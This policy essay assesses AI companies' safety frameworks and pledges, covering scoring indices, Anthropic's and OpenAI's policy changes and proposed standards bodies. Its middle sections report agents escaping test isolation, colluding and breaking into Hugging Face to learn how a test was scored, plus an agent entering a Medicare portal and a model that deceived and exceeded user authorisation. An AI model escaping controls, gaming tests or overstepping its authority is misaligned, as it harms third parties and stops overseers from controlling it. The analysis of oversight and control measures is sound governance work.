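Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. But all four scored slightly higher overall than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. Meta's score, for example, rose from 1.06 to 1.32.

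A company's overall grade can rise while one important promise gets weaker, because the grade is an average over six domains and the institute has changed some of its indicators. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will stop when its own tests show that it should.

### Objections from the companies' side

The most obvious objection is that raters see only what companies publish, so a developer with excellent security could score zero if its lawyers were cautious about disclosure. Wang and colleagues answer that companies control their own scores, since they can always publish more. They add that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators for protecting weights, so the others could probably publish some too without helping thieves.

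Companies' silence is a good reason to criticise them, but not to conclude that they broke a promise, because only one of the eight White House commitments was to publish anything. The Future of Life Institute was more cautious and did not try to assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they so rarely disclose it.

Stelling and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that companies ought to document the assessed practices publicly and that any resulting legal exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. They accept that their method may rate a company too low if it leaves some of its practices undocumented, or too high if it doesn't follow everything it has written. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which of these errors applies to a given company.

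Critics can also object that the criteria contain opinions. In the AI Safety Index, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer might think a ban is a mistake and still test its models carefully. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

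These choices probably do not change the ranking much, because the two indicators are among ten in one of six domains, and the experts were free to ignore them. The institute concedes that experts' backgrounds shape their judgment, and says it tries to balance this by choosing people from different fields and regions. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Stelling and colleagues' scores are easier to check, because they published a quotation from the framework and a reason for each of the 780.

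Small differences in emphasis can still change a company's score considerably. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to counting only firm written commitments, while other raters also gave credit for safety research and reports on individual models. It seems safer to rely on large gaps between companies, and on findings that hold for nearly all of them, than on any company's exact rank.

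Finally, companies may write their frameworks to score well. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement to each company for every criterion, and a company could paste these suggestions into its next framework. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of four of the Forum's six members. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. A framework written with help from the people who set the criteria will probably score well, though G42 may simply have taken good advice.

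Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring could encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. They hope that audits and California's fines will bring companies' practices closer to their written commitments.

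But the fines also encourage vague promises, while raters give more credit for "we will" than for "we may". A company that wanted to avoid fines and score well could describe its current practices in detail and stay vague about when it would halt development, which would raise its score without committing it to anything new.

### Members and non-members

The Frontier Model Forum's members come out ahead in all three studies.

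| Study | Members' average | Other companies' average | Best non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 74% (six members) | 41% | IBM, 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 24% (six members) | 14% | G42, 24% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2.07 (four members) | 0.64 | Z.ai, 0.88 |

Part of the gap between Forum members and other companies in the White House study is circular, because Wang and colleagues gave companies points for sharing information if they belonged to the Forum. This affects two of the 30 indicators. Excluding both for every company narrows the gap only from about 34 percentage points to 30, so members did have more evidence of keeping their commitments, apart from membership itself.

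Forum members' higher scores do not show that joining made them behave better. The Forum's entry requirements favor companies that are likely to score well even if it does nothing after admitting them. Members are also mostly very large companies with staff to write reports. The comparison group in the White House study includes Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not training frontier models.

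The date of signing is another problem. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The Forum's six current members all signed in July, so the data cannot separate the effect of membership from whatever made a company sign early. The seventh July signer, Inflection, signed the same day but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%. Its low score is what one would expect if membership helped, but it is a single company.

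A better test would score the same companies before and after they joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after its launch. If their scores had risen faster after that date than those of similar companies that stayed out, there would be some reason to credit the Forum. But two companies would still be a tiny sample, and both also signed the Seoul commitments that month. Researchers who studied the chemical industry could compare thousands of plants and still disagreed about whether membership reduced pollution.

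### Checks on what companies did

A few broken promises are visible without any scoring, such as the six Seoul signatories' failure to publish frameworks. xAI did publish a framework, in which it promised to share its evaluation results. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

California's SB 53, which holds large developers to their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation under it came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

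OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The company's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it.

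OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. A lawyer at Encode replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

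OpenAI may always have intended its reading, but a promise does not restrain a developer much if the developer can wait until the day it releases the model to explain what the promise means. OpenAI would have done better to change the framework first, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", because a company only has to choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

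The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself, because only California's Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer fails to comply (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different event, the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out in July. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The remedies may be one reason. SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press'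 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If the state wins on this point, companies could be liable for misleading safety assurances even where no AI law requires such assurances.

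No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments.

OpenAI had the highest score of all 16 companies in the White House study. It also led the risk assessment domain of the AI Safety Index, which came out in the same month as the attack. The index's experts praised OpenAI's broad range of tests and its use of outside testers, and they may well have been right. They also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. But they could not have learned from anything OpenAI had published whether agents were getting out of its test environment,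 and OpenAI says it did not know either.

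## Cases in which keeping the standard became costly

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety rules that were becoming burdensome to keep. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to choose between keeping the promise and keeping up with competitors. OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and over the next three months it twice paused much of its training and held back a model it had planned to sell. These cases show that a developer may loosen a rule, miss a danger or accept a delay for safety, but a few cases from two companies are not enough to establish how common any of this is, particularly as most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements.

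### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell short, and the 2024 revision kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy had presented some of these measures as unilateral commitments.

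| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the few experts who can design new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
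| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | A strong argument that it will not do so in a way that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| Automate AI research | Log all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the model itself |

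Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for basic weapons and for sabotage, though it guarantees neither. It makes no such prediction for new kinds of weapons. For those, it plans protections about as strong as its current ones, but it recommends that the industry be able to resist a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

Most of what Anthropic still promises to do alone is explain itself. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose when its models pose significant risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An outside expert must review the report if a model can automate AI research and the public version omits something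 important. These duties are useful, and some had no equivalent in the old policy, but Anthropic could fulfil all of them and still release a model it considered dangerous.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a version of the free-rider problem. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure can mislead governments that rely on it. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". One company's restraint also might not make matters worse. In Gan's model of the race between labs, a slowdown by one lab still reduced the risk.

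Thomas cites the change in arguing that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. Every developer can use Anthropic's argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic does not really dispute this. It writes that having third parties govern all the leading developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

Earlier revisions had already loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define in advance the tests for each new level of danger. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied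 that standard.

Anthropic explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That may well be right, but an argument for relaxing a rule deserves more suspicion when the rule is about to take effect. Other revisions strengthened the standard. The 2024 version added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review.

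### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, so Anthropic overstates how firm the old policy was when it says the policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic reversed the default in the new version, which commits it to delay development only if it knows certain things about its rivals.

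Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, adopted the same clauses, and its model Petrel could do the work of Halden's entire research staff. If Halden had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model, it would have to wait until it could make a strong argument that Petrel was safe. If it had strong evidence that every close competitor could make such an argument, it would have to match their safety before going on. Neither promise would apply if even one competitor close behind were careless, or if Halden didn't have enough information to tell which situation it was in. Anthropic expects to lack that information "in many cases".

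Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. This does not oblige it to pause, which any company is already free to do.

Both promises also depend on what counts as automating AI research, which Anthropic redefined in April and again in July 2026. A model can meet the definition by replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or by helping to double the rate of AI progress. The July revision clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Until a model crosses it, Anthropic has not promised to delay because of what rivals do, even for a model that could help design new biological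 weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the opposite default, requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards unless it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases, so the full text allows exceptions in more cases than the summary suggests.

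The conditions on OpenAI's clause are weaker than they look. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. It must also find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Once anyone can use the rival's unguarded model, a second may add little risk, so this condition is easiest to meet in the situation the clause was written for. The requirement to announce the change may be the strongest condition, since it would at least let customers and governments object.

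| Developer | Effect of rivals' conduct | If the facts about rivals are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | It could reconsider its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalents | Its safeguards stayed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It must delay if it clearly leads or if all close rivals are careful | It has made no promise to delay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Its safeguards stay |
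| Google DeepMind | It may make some measures depend on whether others adopt them | It has to use its judgement |
| Meta | Rivals' models form part of the baseline for judging its own | It has to estimate what those models can do |

Meta hardly needs a separate clause about rivals, because their releases raise its baseline without anyone announcing a change to the rules.

An industry body could help with all of these clauses. If the Frontier Model Forum's members told each other enough about their safeguards, Anthropic could more often establish that its promise to delay applied, and OpenAI would be less likely to lower its safeguards because it was mistaken about a competitor.

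### OpenAI's rule for critical models

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a High level and a Critical level for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. If a model reaches this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards strong enough for a Critical model. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

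On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in a coming model called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later the company was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was supposed to update the framework first, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical before the company had done so.

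It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads remained paused but that some training and testing already met the company's new security requirements. OpenAI was entitled to continue if those requirements count as the missing Critical standard, but it should have stopped completely if they were only a partial answer. OpenAI makes that decision itself, and it can end the halt as soon as it writes a standard.

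According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, the threshold had been theoretical until Astra crossed it. In response, OpenAI added monitoring for all uses of Astra with software tools and trained it to refuse more cyber requests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported the model's debut on 3 September 2026, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

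OpenAI has tightened its rules. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) that involves tools and its more capable models. It also requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to the public.

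OpenAI announced many of these requirements in blog posts. California law holds a developer to its published framework, so a promise that appears only in a blog post may not be binding there. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to set out their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further. This separation is convenient for a company with obligations in several countries, but it could also let the company limit the document that regulators enforce to the minimum and put its ambitions in the other.

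### Two break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In an independent investigation published that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

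The framework's entry on cybersecurity already warned that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. But at the High level, the framework called for safeguards against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test may not count as one. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because the company had concentrated on models its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

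The break-in was also easy to overlook because an intrusion into a software platform falls far below the framework's definition of severe harm. But it showed that agents could escape a test and work together outside it, which could matter a great deal with a more capable model. A framework for catastrophes needs to include a way to learn from smaller failures, as the nuclear industry discovered after Three Mile Island.

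By 10 August, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed security incidents involving their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Meta's model entered another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly.

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a member that noticed an escape could have used the Forum's information-sharing agreement to warn the others. But OpenAI could not warn them about an escape it had not noticed. The agreement also did not protect Hugging Face, which is not one of the six members.

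The delay was much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Neither OpenAI's framework nor the Forum's agreement clearly required the company to tell Australia sooner. In the framework's transparency section, OpenAI promises test results and explanations for major deployments but does not mention notifying people whose systems a model has entered. The Forum's agreement covers sharing among members, not reporting to governments. California's law would probably not have helped either. It counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone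 dies or is injured, and developers report such incidents to the state, not the victim.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI also restrained itself several times in 2026, for reasons that varied more than its public statements about "safety standards" suggest.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had not caught | Internal judgement |
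| July to August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Mostly internal judgement |
| August | The release of Astra | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Written threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | A failed assumption in its safety case |
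| September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Deception and exceeding its authority | Internal judgement |

The July case began before OpenAI had announced any wider pause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited use by its own staff. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. No threshold required these steps, so someone had to notice the problem and decide that it was serious.

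Only the delay to Astra followed fairly directly from a published threshold, and it also had another cause. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the release was late partly because the company had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in, and partly because it then took extra time on safety.

The September pause came closest to a rule working as intended. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe. One relied on the assumption that a model in training could not reach the live internet. When a model reached it on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused similar work on all its most capable models, as *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Safety cases are useful here because the company states in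 advance which facts it is relying on, so everyone can see when one turns out to be false.

OpenAI said in August that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Unless the alert had a lower priority, OpenAI missed its target by about two hours. It has since built a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

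On 28 September, after the pause had begun, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

OpenAI announced the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that training a model not to give up on hard tasks can also make it more willing to exceed its instructions.

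OpenAI's 2025 framework does not define that bar. Its thresholds for release concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it has no limit on how often a model may misreport its work. Jain's team therefore made a judgement that the published rules did not require, and to its credit chose the more expensive option. The decision also made some commercial sense. A business that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision needs to know what the model did, so OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing this one.

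Outside pressure may have influenced these decisions, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason. In August, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) links the company's caution in September to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Such pressure and a real concern about safety would have led to much the same announcements, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more.

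The costs were real but are hard to measure. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Delays probably cost it more. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, so a pause in training may have cost it less than usual if it could use the idle chips to serve customers.

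Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the company described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. Not every delay is a sign of restraint, since a company may be waiting for chips or fixing an ordinary fault.

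OpenAI's first pause resembled the situation Anthropic had cited for dropping its promise to hold back, in which one developer stops while another carries on. OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks without any announced agreement with its rivals, and still released a leading model soon afterwards. A company can evidently stop alone for a few weeks without falling behind. But Anthropic was concerned about a pause that might last until someone had solved a hard safety problem, and OpenAI has not had to attempt a pause of that kind.

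## Agreements and plans for audit and enforcement

For its pauses in 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Several plans from the same year would give some of those decisions to others. They range in ambition from statements of principle that no company has signed to a plan that would let the government ban a dangerous model. The plan with the most support is modeled on the regulator of American stockbrokers.

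### How FINRA disciplines brokers

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator with similar powers would probably also need a government agency to review its harshest penalties.

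Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. They add that this majority can mean less than it seems if the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. It also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG may have had an interest in finding fault, because it advises law firms that handle securities disputes, but zero is still strikingly low for an industry of more than 3,000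 firms.

An AI version of FINRA would have far fewer members, which could make discipline harder. FINRA can expel a small broker without most investors noticing. If six developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, one departure would remove a sixth of its budget, and banning a leading developer would cut off millions of customers. Both risks could discourage the regulator from imposing severe penalties.

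### The chief executives' proposals

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would get most of its money from industry and answer to the federal government. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members should form a majority of the board. He hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

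The standards body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, whether it was American or foreign, open-weight or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and could also cover deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew.

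Hassabis would begin by consulting developers about the tests, but he wants the body to eventually write its own secret ones. A company that knows the questions can prepare for them. If Halden, the imaginary developer, had helped write a biology test, it could train its model Petrel to refuse the exact questions on it. Petrel would then pass, but it might still answer those questions if they were reworded.

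A thirty-day review period is also rather short. Halden's first team of specialists needed nine days to defeat Petrel's safeguards, and its second team tried for three weeks without success. Those two attempts would fill the thirty days, leaving no time for the repair between them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for something stricter five weeks earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would have to assess each powerful model for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could work for an agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected, so the plan allows for private expertise but leaves the final decision to the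 government.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's accompanying legislative proposal, which would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. The summary gives no percentage, but even a 1% fine would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, 200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

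OpenAI has made two proposals, one national and one international. Its federal blueprint of June 2026 would require a government centre to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, though Khan finds that the blueprint gives little detail on how.

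Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That agency cannot punish a country itself, and reports serious violations to the UN Security Council. Altman's forum would instead rely on countries and companies wanting access to the best models, so this would work only while its members have models that nobody else can match.

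The differences would matter most if Petrel failed its tests. Under Amodei's plan, the government could forbid the release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Halden could release Petrel and face lawsuits if someone got hurt. At first, Hassabis's body could only advise against the release, but it might later be able to keep Petrel out of the American market. Altman's forum could cut Halden off from other members' technology.

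A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to guarantee outside evaluators access to internal systems too, along with several years of funding, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks the American government seemed likely to adopt Hassabis's idea. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI standards body under the SEC. The plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia contributed, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,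 a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, people familiar with the plan told The Information that it would have no government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its reported tasks would fill several of the gaps that the Frontier Model Forum leaves:

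- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- deciding who is qualified to audit a developer.

The second and fourth tasks may be the most useful. A common reporting rule might have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about its agent's intrusion much sooner. A list of qualified auditors would stop a developer from hiring a friendly firm with no relevant expertise and calling the result an independent audit.

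The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. 李 reports that some people in the working group wanted it to supplement government testing, which they thought might lack the resources for increasingly complex models. The group also hadn't settled who could join or how the authority would share the work with government testers. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

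Stan reports that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers either. They could grant some powers by contract, for example by agreeing in advance to pay fines, though a company might resign rather than pay. The authority could still withdraw a member's certification, which would hurt the member if large customers or insurers required it. The authority would also need to take care under antitrust law if losing certification kept a rival out of the market.

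The reported candidates for the authority's leadership suggest that the companies want people whom both political parties and some safety researchers would trust. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's testing centre, were possible scientific advisers. Some of them had not been approached, so the list is better evidence of whom the companies want than of who will run the authority.

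The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator claimed an October launch, which conflicts with that timetable, and no established outlet seems to have reported a launch by early December. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries by creating a new body. The authority should be judged by whether it can take action against its founders that they dislike.

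### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. xAI signed although it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

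The accord calls for four layers of control. If one of Halden's agents escaped from a test, they would work roughly like this:

| Layer | Who | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the controls | Monitoring detects the escape and someone stops the agent |
| 2 | A separate internal team | It finds out why the test environment leaked and checks that staff have repaired it |
| 3 | An external auditor or evaluator | It tests whether the monitoring and the repair work |
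| 4 | An independent committee of the board | It hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they found |

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, because people who run a system are often poor judges of whether it works. The arrangement also addresses recent AI failures better than a check just before release. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which a model used tools, and a second team assigned to look for such gaps might have noticed.

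The accord is weakest if the board does nothing, because it creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

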